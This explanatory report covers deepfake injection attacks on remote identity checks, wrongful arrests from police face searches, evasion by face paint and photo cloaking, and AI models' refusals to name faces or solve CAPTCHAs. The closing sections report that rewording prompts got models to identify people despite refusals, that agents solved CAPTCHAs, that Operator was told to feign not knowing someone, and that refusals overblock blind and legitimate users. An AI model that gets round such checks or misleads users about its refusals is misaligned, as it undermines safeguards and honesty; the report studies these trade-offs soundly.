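The test shows that this attack can work, but not how often it works or how often criminals use it. The company has a commercial interest in the result, which iProov (2025) presents as confirming a critical weakness in remote identity checks. Nobody lost money in the test. PromptRiskDB's *Live Deepfake Image Injection*, a copy of MITRE's record, lists "Financial Harm" as the last step, but says only that the researchers "could then have caused" it.

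### What one accepted face leads to

Passing one identity check can help a fraudster pass the next. A bank account in a victim's name can receive stolen money and may also make a credit application more believable. According to Security.NL's *OM eist celstraf voor omzeilen van ID-scan en verificatiemethodes van bank*, Dutch police found a chat in which the ABN AMRO defendant discussed opening an account with another person's identity, applying for credit cards and ordering phones.

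Phone lines are useful to fraudsters because many services send security codes to them. The Spanish investigators linked the Murcia suspect to more than 320 lines, most of them taken out under stolen identities. An electronic certificate is even more powerful, because its holder can sign contracts as the victim and, in Spain, see the victim's tax and social security records.

La Voz de Galicia's *Desarticulan una trama con 37 víctimas que suplantaba identidades para hacer apuestas* (2026) describes another Spanish case, in which a group is accused of posting fake job offers, asking applicants for copies of their identity documents and videos of themselves, and then opening betting accounts in their names. Police learned of the fraud when one man received a tax demand for betting gains he had never made. They have identified 37 victims. The newspaper doesn't mention deepfakes, and the group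 may not have needed them, since the victims had supplied real videos.

A fraudster who gets into an existing account may take money directly. In Caixin Global's *The Heated Fight Against Facial Recognition Scams* (2022), a Beijing resident named Li describes losing 430,000 yuan ($60,680) within minutes in June 2021, although the bank was supposed to confirm the transfer with a face check.

The table applies the five questions to the three main cases.

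| | Shanghai invoices | ABN AMRO accounts | Spanish certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does passing give access to? | The power to issue official invoices | A bank account in a victim's name | A signature that others accept as the victim's |
| What does one success cost, and how often can the attacker repeat it? | A cheap photograph and a prepared phone, for each new identity | A copied document and an altered picture, 47 times | A forged card and a live call for each attempt, 38 times |
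| Who bears the loss? | Taxpayers, and perhaps the people impersonated | People cheated through the accounts, the people impersonated and the bank | The people impersonated, and anyone who relies on the signature |
| Can it be undone? | Partly, if officials recover the tax from the buyers | The bank can close an account, but the money may be gone | The company can cancel a certificate, but the victim may have to contest what the fraudster signed |
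| What other check remains? | Tax inspections | The bank's later monitoring | Staff on the call, and a review of suspicious requests |

In all three cases, the organisation that ran the check bore only part of the loss. A bank that accepts a false customer may write off a few hundred euros, while a stranger loses their savings to a phone scammer who uses the account. If the bank considers only its own losses, it will spend too little on the check.

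### Why a stolen face stays stolen

A stolen photograph of a face remains useful to fraudsters for years, at every service that relies on faces, because the victim can't change their face the way they could change a leaked password. The victim often has no account to reset, because the fraudster opens accounts at companies where the victim has never been a customer. The government can replace an identity card and cancel its number, but the new card will show the same face.

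Faces are not secret. Xinhuanet's *Beware! Waving your hands in pictures may result in fingerprint theft* (2019) quotes Deng Huijie, a security professor in Singapore, as saying that photographs posted online had unlocked the face checks of 70% of users in a test. The article does not name the systems Deng tested, and newer ones may do better. A face check can still be secure if it reliably establishes that the person is present, just as a guard can recognise an employee whose picture is on the company's website.

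Identity checks can add to the supply of stolen face images, because every organisation that collects selfies and documents may leak them. Some of the photographs in the ABN AMRO case came from an earlier data leak. One of the bank's customers had complained that the bank's request for a document scan and a selfie invaded their privacy, and that the bank had other ways to recognise them. Kifid (2025), the Dutch complaints body for financial services, rejected the complaint, finding that the bank had a legitimate interest.

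### Are these adversarial examples?

AVID files the Shanghai case under "Adversarial Example", and MITRE calls it an adversarial attack. MITRE's record, as copied in PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, lists "Evade AI Model" as one of the attack's steps. But the attackers didn't need to calculate a small change to a picture's pixels.

Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example broadly, as any input designed to cause a model to make a mistake. The Shanghai videos meet this definition if a trained liveness model classified them as live. If the system instead accepted whatever the phone sent, no model made a mistake, and the attack was closer to ordinary hacking. It is unclear from the published accounts which happened.

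The blended selfies in the ABN AMRO case fit the definition better. The fraudster made them so that the face recogniser would match a picture containing much of his own face to someone else, and it did, though he probably didn't need to know its gradients or scores.

Training a facial recognition model to resist adversarial noise would not have stopped the Shanghai videos. *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (2023), which studies face checks split between a phone and a server, notes that earlier work examined whether such models resist adversarial attacks but paid less attention to the verification procedure around them.

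Criminals have good reasons to prefer these simpler methods. The attack on Amazon Rekognition needs similarity scores that outsiders rarely see, whereas an injected video needs only a picture of the victim and can work against several companies' checks. Fraudsters do not need technical skill, because other criminals sell the tools. 404 Media's *'HELLO BOSS'* describes software, marketed to scammers, that swaps faces live on ordinary video-call services.

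MITRE's catalogue includes an attack that used physical objects to make a commercial face identification service misidentify someone. However, PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* lists it as an exercise by MITRE's own team, not a crime.

This evidence may miss more technical attacks, because police and banks learn mainly about frauds that go wrong, and a company that finds a false account may never work out how someone opened it. Criminals could also turn to laboratory methods if companies block the easier attacks. For now, though, a company that has not yet defended against injected video has little reason to defend against adversarial noise first.

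### Detecting injected video

A company can look for signs of injected video in the picture itself or in the accompanying data, as slides by iProov (2023) explain. The picture may contain traces of a face swap, such as a blurred edge along the jaw. The data may show that the video came from a virtual camera, software that presents itself to an app as a camera. *Virtual camera detection* trains a model to tell real cameras from virtual ones and reports that it works, but notes that earlier research reveals little about how such detectors perform in practice.

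Both methods have weaknesses. As face-swapping software improves, it leaves fainter traces in the picture. The accompanying data comes from a device that the attacker owns and may have modified. Some honest people also use virtual cameras, for example to blur the background on video calls.

Asking the applicant to blink or turn their head is no longer enough either. The Shanghai videos already contained such movements, and SecurityBrief reports that current tools can reproduce the facial motion these checks require.

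Even a good detector would let some attacks through if the attacker could keep trying. If it caught 95% of injected videos and each attempt were independent, someone who made 38 attempts would have an 86% chance of getting at least one past it (1 − 0.95³⁸). The detector would also stop many honest people. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 applications, 200 of which use injected video, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It would catch 190 attacks and flag 998 honest applicants, so about five out of six flagged applicants would be honest. The bank would need to give these honest applicants another way to prove who they are.

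Phone makers could make the camera more trustworthy. In *安全摄像头的探索与实践*, a presentation about secure cameras, Zhang (2024) describes work on this by a Chinese industry alliance that Ant Group helped to found. The idea is for protected hardware to authenticate the video, so that other software cannot replace it undetected. This doesn't help people with older phones, and a genuine camera can still film a screen. The liveness detectors that Fitzsimmons and Czajka tested usually failed to detect this.

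Independent testing would help buyers compare these defences. In 2023, iProov noted that no recognised global standard existed for testing defences against injection. Europe has since produced a standard, CEN 18099, and InsiderPH's *New EU benchmark targets AI threats to KYC systems* (2025) reports that iProov urges organisations to choose suppliers tested against it. iProov is one such supplier, but a common test is still more informative than companies' own claims.

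### How a second factor changes the outcome

A second factor is evidence, such as a code or a physical card, that the applicant must provide in addition to a face. It helps most when a thief who has the victim's picture does not also have the code or card.

Suppose an attacker passes the face check half the time. In 38 attempts, they would open 19 accounts on average. If they also had to pass an independent second check that they passed only 1% of the time, they would open 0.19 accounts on average, so most such attackers would open none.

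A code sent to a phone number provides much less protection if the applicant chooses the number. A fraudster with 320 phone lines could enter one of them. The code is useful only if the organisation already knows that the number belongs to the real person, and a bank rarely knows this about a new customer.

A small payment from an existing bank account is better evidence. When ABN AMRO introduced sign-up by smartphone, it asked new customers for a payment of €0.01 along with a selfie and a photo of their identity document, according to Biometric Update's *ABN Amro banking customers can confirm ID with a selfie*. Reports of the recent fraud do not mention whether the bank still required the payment. It helps only if the bank checks that the name on the other account matches and the other bank checked its customer properly. Requiring it also excludes anyone without a bank account.

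Many passports and identity cards contain a chip with a digitally signed copy of the holder's photograph. If the bank requires applicants to read the chip with their phone, a scan of a would-be tenant's passport is no longer enough, and software can detect a replaced photograph. A blended selfie might still pass, but the fraudster would need the actual document. The requirement also excludes honest applicants who don't have a document with a chip or a phone that can read it.

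A second factor gives less protection against a scammer who persuades the victim to help. A caller claiming to be a police officer investigating Li for money laundering told her to move her money to a new account, and she did. Someone in her position might also read out a code or present a card. A bank could instead delay large transfers to new accounts, which would give the customer time to call the real police.

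## False matches and evasion in police facial recognition

When police search a database for an unknown person's face, a false match gives them a suspect rather than giving someone access to an account. The suspect may be innocent and in the database only because of a driving licence photograph.

### Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit

In 2018, someone stole several watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which later represented Robert Williams, describes the investigation in *Williams v. City of Detroit*. Detroit police sent a blurry still from the shop's security video to the Michigan State Police, whose face recognition search returned an expired driving licence photograph of Williams as a possible match. He was nowhere near the shop during the theft.

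The police then put Williams's photograph in a lineup and showed it to a theft-prevention contractor for Shinola. The contractor had not been in the shop that day and had seen the thief only in the same poor video, so the lineup mostly repeated the software's comparison. A detective applied for an arrest warrant without telling the magistrate about these weaknesses.

In January 2020, officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for 30 hours in a crowded, dirty cell. He sued, and in June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 (White, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, 2024).

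The settlement also changed police procedure. Bloomberg Law's *Facial Recognition Use Limited by Detroit Cops Due to Settlement* (2024) reports that officers may no longer arrest someone because of a face match alone, or because a witness picked that person from a lineup held directly after the search. According to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy*, officers need independent and reliable evidence against a suspect before they hold a lineup. The city must train its officers and audit every case since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant. The court can enforce the agreement for four years. The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* explains that examiners must disclose anything that makes a search less reliable.

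### Sixteen known arrests

Williams's arrest was the first wrongful arrest based on a false facial recognition match to become public. In June 2026, the ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest* put the number of known victims in the United States at 15. The ACLU's lists do not include Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose case made news in November, so the total is at least 16.

These were ordinary errors and not attacks. The software returned an innocent person's picture, and police treated it as an identification.

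The true number is probably higher, because a suspect may never learn that police used face recognition. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams arrested in 2021, but her case became public only in April 2026. According to the ACLU of Maryland, a detective told the court that she had been "identified" and did not mention the software. Nobody has published how many searches American police make, so the share that end in a wrongful arrest is unknown.

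ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against Ryan Kilmer, the detective who had linked him to a fraudulent cheque. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an AI's uncorroborated conclusion, and that Kilmer did not, at this stage, have qualified immunity, which often protects officials from paying damages. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided whether Osorio's account is true.

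Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that the bank's cameras recorded the suspect's face unobstructed, so poor images were not the problem. Judging by the images in the court file, Osorio had little in common with the suspect beyond being a Black man with facial hair. Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025 (ID Tech gives the year as 2024), and he spent 15 days in custody. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska.

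Courts may decide differently if a witness has also picked the suspect. In August 2025, a judge dismissed Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit against a Detroit officer, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). A carjacking victim had chosen Woodruff's photograph from a lineup, and the judge found that her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, the reasonable grounds an arrest requires. So a lineup can protect an officer in court even if it adds little evidence. Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal.

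### How database size affects false matches

If a search compares one picture with N pictures of other people, and the false match rate is f, the expected number of false candidates is:

f × N

Florida's police database, FACES, held over 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit by Robert Dillon, whom Florida police wrongly arrested in 2024. The table compares FACES with two smaller collections.

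| Pictures searched | False match rate 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (staff of a company) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 180,000 (a police watchlist) | 18 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 38.5 million (FACES) | 3,850 | 385 | 38.5 |

A threshold that would almost never match one employee to another therefore produces dozens of false candidates in a state database. All the candidates are wrong if the culprit's picture isn't in the database. Even if it is there and passes the threshold, only about one candidate in 40 is the right one.

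Police can use a much stricter threshold. At a threshold of 60 in the National Physical Laboratory's test, Corsight's software made about one false match in 360 million comparisons. If false alerts kept growing in proportion to the list, a search of 38.5 million pictures at that threshold would return a wrong face about one time in ten. But detectives with a blurry picture and no other leads have a reason to look at matches with lower scores. Some systems also return a list of the closest faces, which may contain dozens or hundreds of people.

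The closest wrong face in a database of 38.5 million will usually look more like the culprit than the closest in a database of 1,000, so it is also more likely to deceive a person who checks the result. The formula does not capture this effect.

### Why human review failed

The usual safeguard against false matches is to have a person check them. Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police, told A&E that its technology generates leads and does not make identifications. The police departments in the Osorio and Dillon cases had written policies to the same effect. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, describe how often such policies failed. The table combines their accounts with claims from the lawsuits, some of which the police dispute.

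| Person arrested | Apparent confirmation of the match | Evidence against it | Time held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | An officer compared the faces | He was miles away, and police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results | 10 days |
| Kimberlee Williams | Officers compared the faces | She lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland | 6 months |
| Robert Dillon | A restaurant manager chose him from a lineup | He lived over 300 miles away, and police cameras had not recorded his vehicles in the area | Overnight |
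| Jason Killinger | None | He was carrying identity cards in another name | Several hours |
| Alain Osorio | The detective compared the faces | He was at work in Nebraska | 15 days |

A lineup is meant to test whether a witness recognises the suspect among similar people, so police normally choose the other photographs for their resemblance to the suspect. But face recognition picks a suspect for resembling the culprit, and the people chosen to resemble that suspect usually look less like the culprit. A good memory of the culprit may therefore lead a witness to choose an innocent suspect. According to Dillon's complaint, the witness then repeats the software's error instead of checking it. This happened in more than half of the 15 cases the ACLU counted.

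The Dillon case shows how certain such a witness can be. The manager of the restaurant where a man had approached a child wrote that she was "100% percent sure" of her choice, although she had been busy that night, had not seen everything the man did, and was choosing more than two months later. She had also described the man as a regular customer, which hardly fitted Dillon, who lived 300 miles away. According to the complaint, the officer left this out of his warrant application, which did say that the software had found a "93% match". A magistrate could easily read that as a 93% chance that Dillon was the man, but a similarity score is not a probability.

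Officers who compare the two pictures themselves have the same difficulty, because the software has already selected for resemblance. The complaint gives an average error rate of about 30% for professional face examiners in simulated searches, but it does not name the study or separate wrong acceptances from wrong rejections. If examiners wrongly accepted 30% of lookalikes, about 12 of the 38.5 false candidates from a search of FACES would remain. A check that does not depend on the face, such as where each candidate was, could rule out far more. If only one person in 1,000 in the database could have been near the crime, this check would leave an average of 0.04 false candidates.

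Some officers had evidence against a match and explained it away. Killinger was leaving a casino in Reno when its software matched him to a man the casino had banned. He showed identity cards in his own name, including a driving licence with his photograph. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer suspected that Killinger was conspiring with someone at the agency that issues licences, and arrested him. The officer later testified that the match had needed corroboration and that there was none.

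These cases show that human review adds little protection when the reviewer only looks at the same faces again. Detroit's requirement for independent evidence addresses this weakness directly, though it would not help if police misjudged that evidence too. The cases do not show how often human review fails, because when a reviewer correctly rejects a match, there is no arrest to report.

### What a deliberate false match could add

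The known errors suggest how much harm an attacker could do by deliberately making the software match an innocent person. Kimberlee Williams lost six months and her job. Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman whom police wrongly linked to bank thefts in North Dakota, also spent about six months in jail. She lost her home, car and belongings, according to her lawsuit, described in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*.

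An accidental match implicates someone who looks similar to the suspect, and several people matched this way could show that they had been in another state. An attacker could instead choose a victim who lived near the crime and had no alibi. One false match can also affect other investigations. After face recognition linked Kimberlee Williams to a fraud in one Maryland county, a bank investigator told police in two other Maryland counties that she was a suspect in that case, and they charged her as well.

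None of the 16 known arrests is documented as the result of such an attack. The Lipps case is the least clear. Wendela writes in *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing* that the photograph that led police to Lipps was connected to a fake identity card used in the thefts. If the thief put Lipps's picture on the card, the software may have matched it correctly, and the forgery would have misled the police. This is unconfirmed, and it would be identity theft rather than an adversarial example.

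Framing someone with a pattern such as the printed glasses would be difficult. The attacker would not see the police system's scores and could not easily try again. The victim would need to be in the database and rank high in the results. In a search of FACES, a victim whose score barely passed a one-in-a-million threshold would rank below about 38 strangers on average. A reviewer might also notice that the person in the video looks nothing like the victim, although the Osorio case suggests police cannot count on this.

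### Dodging as crime and as protection

Police regard it as a failure when a wanted person walks past their camera unrecognised. A protester may have a good reason to avoid recognition by the same camera. A stalking victim may also have a good reason to avoid recognition, if the stalker could use a face search to find their name or address. The same evasion technique can help all three, so its success rate alone does not show whether it does harm.

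| | Innocent person falsely matched | Wanted person dodges | Protester or stalking victim dodges |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does success give access to? | Nothing, unless someone caused the match to frame the victim | A chance to stay free | Privacy or safety |
| What does one success cost, and how often can the person repeat it? | An accidental match costs nobody any effort, and any search can produce one | A mask or face paint, each time | A mask or face paint, or altering each photograph before posting it |
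| Who bears the loss? | The person arrested, and the city if it pays damages | Possible future victims | Often nobody |
| Can it be undone? | Prosecutors can drop charges, but nobody can return the time in jail | Police may find the person later, but not always before further harm | Yes, if someone later identifies the person |
| What other check remains? | Evidence that does not depend on the face | Officers, witnesses and other records | Officers, witnesses and other records |

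Face paint can help someone evade facial recognition without special equipment. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, searched for stripes and chevrons that would disrupt recognition on any face. They adjusted the width, angle and colours of each pattern to lower the similarity that a recognition model computed between photographs of the same person. They then painted three patterns on 20 volunteers, which took five to ten minutes each, and tested photographs of the painted faces on ten models.

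Without paint, the models recognised the volunteers 99.5% of the time on average. A random pattern reduced this to 94.9%, and the best computed pattern to 80.2%. In a simulation that used an AI image generator to add the paint, the same pattern had reduced it to 26.2%, so the simulation greatly exaggerated the protection. Results also varied widely between models. With the best pattern, one version of FaceNet recognised people only 48.7% of the time, but five of the ten models still recognised them more than 90% of the time.

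The paint gives weak protection to a protester who passes several cameras. If each photograph had an independent 80.2% chance of a match, the chance of avoiding a match in three photographs would be under 1%. Photographs taken moments apart are not independent, so the real chance may be higher. The test also used good lighting and high-quality pictures, which made painted faces easier to match than they would be on many streets. Some volunteers could not unlock their own phones while painted, and Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that the paint might work better against systems with strict thresholds or very large databases.

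They also argue that criminals would gain little from it, because covering the face is simpler and hides more. That seems right, but it also applies to protesters wherever they can legally wear masks. Bright stripes may also draw the attention of officers who would otherwise have ignored the wearer.

Fawkes, a free program from the University of Chicago, protects photographs before people post them online by adding small changes called a cloak. The cloak moves a picture's template away from the person's real one but leaves the picture looking much the same. Suppose a person's real template is (1, 0) and the cloaked photographs have the template (0.6, 0.8). If someone builds a database from the cloaked photographs and searches it with an ordinary picture of the person, the similarity is 0.6, which a system with a threshold of 0.9 would reject. If the database also contains one uncloaked photograph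 with the template (0.98, 0.2), that photograph gives a similarity of 0.98 and the search succeeds.

Shawn Shan, Emily Wenger and their co-authors, who created the photo-cloaking tool Fawkes, reported in 2020 that it prevented recognition at least 95% of the time. The rate was at least 80% when the facial recognition operator also had some uncloaked photographs of the person. People had downloaded Fawkes more than 840,000 times by May 2022.

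The protection may not last, because a cloak cannot be changed once someone has copied the photograph, while the database's owner can keep changing the recognition model. In 2021, Evani Radiya-Dixit and co-authors tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey. They found that newer models could recognise people in photographs cloaked against older ones, and that anyone with access to a cloaking tool could train a model to resist it. A stalking victim who relied on Fawkes in 2020 could therefore become searchable later without posting anything new.

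Cloaking also gives little protection against databases like FACES, which contain mugshots and driving licence photographs. Even if Robert Williams had cloaked every picture he posted, the search would still have found his old licence photograph.

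## OpenAI's limits on face identification and CAPTCHA solving

Companies that make general AI models have to decide whether their products will name strangers in photographs or solve CAPTCHAs for users. OpenAI faced both questions in 2023, when it prepared to release GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes how OpenAI tested and restricted the model.

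### What OpenAI tested before release

OpenAI was concerned about privacy, the laws on analysing faces, and biased results. According to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous*, the legal concern was about places that require consent to use biometric data. OpenAI also feared that a powerful, widely available CAPTCHA solver would defeat security measures against bots, and it saw a risk in AI systems accessing websites intended for people.

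OpenAI measured how often the model declined a request and how often it picked the right answer from five options. It ran both tests on face identification, using public collections of photographs of celebrities and members of Congress, and pictures of employees to represent less public people. The model refused more than 98% of requests to identify someone, and OpenAI reduced its accuracy to 0%.

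The 0% score suggests that the model was declining to choose, since random guesses among five options would be right about 20% of the time. It does not show that the model couldn't recognise anyone. OpenAI ran these tests itself and did not report how well the refusal worked against users who tried to get round it.

For CAPTCHAs, OpenAI listed only an accuracy test and published neither a score nor a refusal rate. Section 2.4 of the card sets out which requests about pictures of people the model refuses, but it contains no refusal rule for CAPTCHAs. The model refuses to identify someone or to say whether two photographs show the same person. It also refuses to state sensitive traits such as age or race, or to draw conclusions that a picture cannot support, such as someone's personality.

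The card is therefore evidence that OpenAI worried about both abilities, but it documents a refusal only for face identification. OpenAI may still have restricted CAPTCHA solving in some way it did not describe. It had examined samples of early users' requests partly to see how often people asked the model to solve CAPTCHAs.

### What blind users lost

Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for blind and partially sighted people, had early access to GPT-4V. Its users could photograph something with a phone and have the model describe it. The trial began in March 2023 with nearly 200 people. By September there were 16,000, who together requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

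The restrictions on faces made the tool much less useful for pictures of people. Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) told users that OpenAI's system might blur faces or leave them out of descriptions, and that the app might refuse some pictures. Users complained that they couldn't check their own appearance or enjoy family photographs and social media, which sighted people can do just by looking.

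Be My Eyes stressed that this complaint was about describing faces, not identifying them, which raised legal questions that would take longer to settle. OpenAI said in the system card that it was designing a way for the app to describe people's faces without naming them. The app could then tell a user that the woman in a photograph has short grey hair and is smiling, but not who she is.

Letting the model describe faces but not identify people is a good compromise because the two abilities have very different risks. A description helps someone check their hair before a job interview, but gives a stalker almost nothing that the photograph didn't already show. One tester called it "incredible" to get descriptions of relatives, including some who had died.

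Under this compromise, a blind woman still could not use the model to find her sister in a wedding photograph. Supplying a labelled picture of her sister would not have helped, because under the rules in section 2.4 the model also refused to compare two faces. Comparing faces is less dangerous than searching through millions of strangers, since it can identify only people whose pictures the user already has, but a stalker could still use it to look for a victim in other people's photographs. OpenAI wrote that it hoped to let blind people identify others one day, and it left open whether blind users should get special treatment.

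### What the companies' rules now allow

In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Kevin Klyman distinguishes rules about what users may do from rules about what a model will do. A company can forbid a use and still sell a model that assists with it, or train a model to refuse requests that its policy permits.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid users to build face recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, or to use real-time biometric identification in public places. Both rules resemble bans in the EU's AI Act, which OpenAI lists for its customers. The policies also generally forbid compromising other people's privacy, but they have no specific rule about asking who is in a single photograph. They do not mention CAPTCHAs, although they prohibit spam, fraud and breaking into other people's systems.

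Anthropic's rule on faces is stricter than OpenAI's. Its developer guide *Vision* states that Claude "cannot be used to name people in images and refuses to do so". This covers celebrities as well as private people. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026) also prohibits users from having Claude operate face recognition software or websites as an agent. It does not mention CAPTCHAs, but it forbids using agents to run multiple accounts to get around a platform's safeguards.

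Google's policy, as Klyman quoted it in 2024, bans "tracking or monitoring people without their consent". Naming a politician in a press photograph would not obviously break that rule. Amazon has the same position as Anthropic, and AWS's *Image understanding limitations* states that its Nova models will refuse to name anyone in a picture or video.

OpenAI's written guidance on CAPTCHAs depends on how the CAPTCHA reaches the model. In its guide to image inputs, OpenAI tells developers that its system blocks CAPTCHAs "for safety reasons". But in *Computer use*, a mid-2026 guide for people building agents, OpenAI says that an agent should ask the user before solving a CAPTCHA. Agents see web pages through screenshots, which are also images, and OpenAI doesn't explain in either guide how the two rules fit together. In the November version of the agent guide, OpenAI tells developers to get approval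 for consequential actions and leaves the details to a separate page.

ChatGPT has its own web agent, which runs in a remote browser. In July 2026, OpenAI warned in *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* that a task "may stop" if a website shows a CAPTCHA. In a later version of the page, OpenAI said that ChatGPT asks the user to take over the browser when it gets stuck.

### What the models have done in practice

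In July 2025, Max Woolf, who blogs as minimaxir (2025), gave six models the same photographs and asked each to name any notable people. Woolf's own profile picture was used to test the models on someone who is not famous.

| Model | Barack Obama | Max Woolf | Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Described the scene only | Described the person only | Described the scene only |
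| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Named | Found nobody notable | Named both |
| Llama 4 Scout | Named | Found nobody notable | Named both, in the wrong order |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Named | Refused | Took Chan for Sheryl Sandberg |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | Named | Found nobody notable | Named both |

After Woolf reworded the instructions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 named Obama, Chan and Zuckerberg too. So the two models could already identify the three, and their refusals were easy to bypass. Neither model could name Woolf, even with the reworded instructions. All six models are now several generations old, and their successors may behave differently. The lack of a written limit in OpenAI's current image guide is weak evidence that its newest models will name people.

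Refusals can also mislead users. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's instructions for Operator, an earlier web agent. If Operator recognised someone in a photograph, it had to say that it did not know who they were, without explaining the policy. A blind user who gets that answer can't tell whether the picture was too blurred or the policy prevented Operator from naming the person.

Evidence on whether ChatGPT's web agents can get past CAPTCHAs is mixed. The OECD's *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns* (2025) describes Reddit screenshots, which nobody had independently verified, of the agent getting past an "I am not a robot" check from the internet company Cloudflare. In August 2026, a reviewer for Learn Prompting's *ChatGPT Can Book and Browse While Signed In As You* saw ChatGPT pause at a check, ask whether to complete it, and then do so. But in MacStories' *Hands-On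 with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer had to step in to log in to a site with a CAPTCHA. Both behaviours are compatible with OpenAI's advice, since an agent may ask permission at one check and get stuck at another.

Developers who use the models directly have met less resistance. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of its reCAPTCHA version 2 tests and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 56%. GPT-5 did much worse, which Roundtable attributes to slow reasoning that ran out of time, not to refusals. In the more recent SolveBind experiments, GPT-5.5 solved most of the simulated CAPTCHAs, so OpenAI's block on submitting CAPTCHAs evidently misses some.

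When an agent fails a CAPTCHA, it can keep legitimate users from getting help with ordinary tasks in services they already use. In the OpenAI forum thread *ChatGPT Agent not passing Cloudflare verification for chatgpt.com*, people describe agents that could not log in to their Shopify, Apollo or Zotero accounts.

OpenAI offers websites a way to admit such agents without a puzzle. Its *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that the browser adds a digital signature to every request. OpenAI makes the signature with a secret key, and the website checks it with a matching public key. A spammer's program can claim to be ChatGPT, but it can't produce the signature without the secret key. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, the other label on the agent's requests can look like an ordinary Chrome browser's, so the signature identifies the agent more reliably.

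The signature shows which company's agent is visiting, so a shop could let ChatGPT compare prices but still block it from buying scarce tickets. However, each website has to set this up, and many will not bother.

### Whether refusals only send people elsewhere

A refusal prevents harm only if the user doesn't get the same result from another tool. Critics of refusals can point to many alternatives.

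Specialised systems identify faces better than chatbots do. The Decoder noted in 2023 that GPT-4 could recognise only people with many pictures online, while Clearview AI and PimEyes could identify far more people. PimEyes is a website open to the public. People can also download an open model such as Qwen and run it privately, where its developer has no practical way to enforce rules on its use.

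These facts also weaken the case for refusing to name celebrities. A general model mostly recognises people who have the least to lose from being identified in a news photograph, and it mostly can't recognise the private people who most need protection. Refusing hinders people with harmless purposes, such as Woolf, who wanted to sort and search a collection of images, or a blind person who wants to know who is in a newspaper picture.

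Two developments could make a refusal matter more for private people. Future models may recognise them directly, as Woolf warns, and an agent can upload a stranger's photograph to a face-search website for its user without recognising the face itself. Anthropic bans the use of such websites, and OpenAI trained its agent not to look up or infer personal data that people reasonably expect to stay private. Limits like these protect private people better than a rule against naming Obama does. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent correctly refused privacy-invasive tasks 98.5% of the time.

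The alternatives also take some effort. A person curious about a stranger on a train might ask a chatbot already open on their phone, but not look for a face-search service. Klyman argues that a clear rule can have some effect even when nobody enforces it, because most users are not bad actors. A determined stalker will still make the effort, and nobody has measured how many people give up after a refusal.

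Refusing to identify faces also prevents a chatbot from giving wrong names, and the existence of better face-search engines does not excuse such errors. Mistral's model confused Chan with Sheryl Sandberg, who looks nothing like her, and minimaxir roughly estimated that even Gemini was right only a little over 90% of the time. If a chatbot named the wrong person in a video of a crime, it could lead to a false accusation, as police face searches already have, but without a detective's other evidence to correct the mistake.

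The argument that refused users can simply switch to other tools is much stronger for CAPTCHAs than for face identification. Solving services and free image-recognition models are both far cheaper than a frontier model, so a spammer loses little when ChatGPT refuses. The United Nations University describes a working solver built from a modified browser and an ordinary AI vision model.

The argument does not address OpenAI's other concern about CAPTCHAs, which was that AI systems would gain access to places intended for people. That concern includes an agent passing a check its user never meant it to pass. The availability of cheap solving services does not justify letting an agent do this without asking.

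### Which refusal prevents more harm

The two refusals can be compared by the harm each prevents for every legitimate use it blocks. Suppose a company refuses b harmful requests and g legitimate ones. If q is the share of harmful users who fail to get the same result elsewhere, and H is the average harm each of them would have done, the ratio is:

(b × q × H) / g

Nobody has published values for these quantities, so the numbers here are invented to show what the comparison depends on. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 refused requests to name private strangers come from people who would harass the person, and a quarter of those 20 give up when refused. Refusing all 1,000 requests then prevents five cases of harassment and blocks 980 legitimate requests. Now suppose that half of 1,000 refused CAPTCHAs come from people making fake accounts, but only 1% of those people have no other way to pass. Refusing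 then prevents five fake accounts and blocks 500 legitimate uses.

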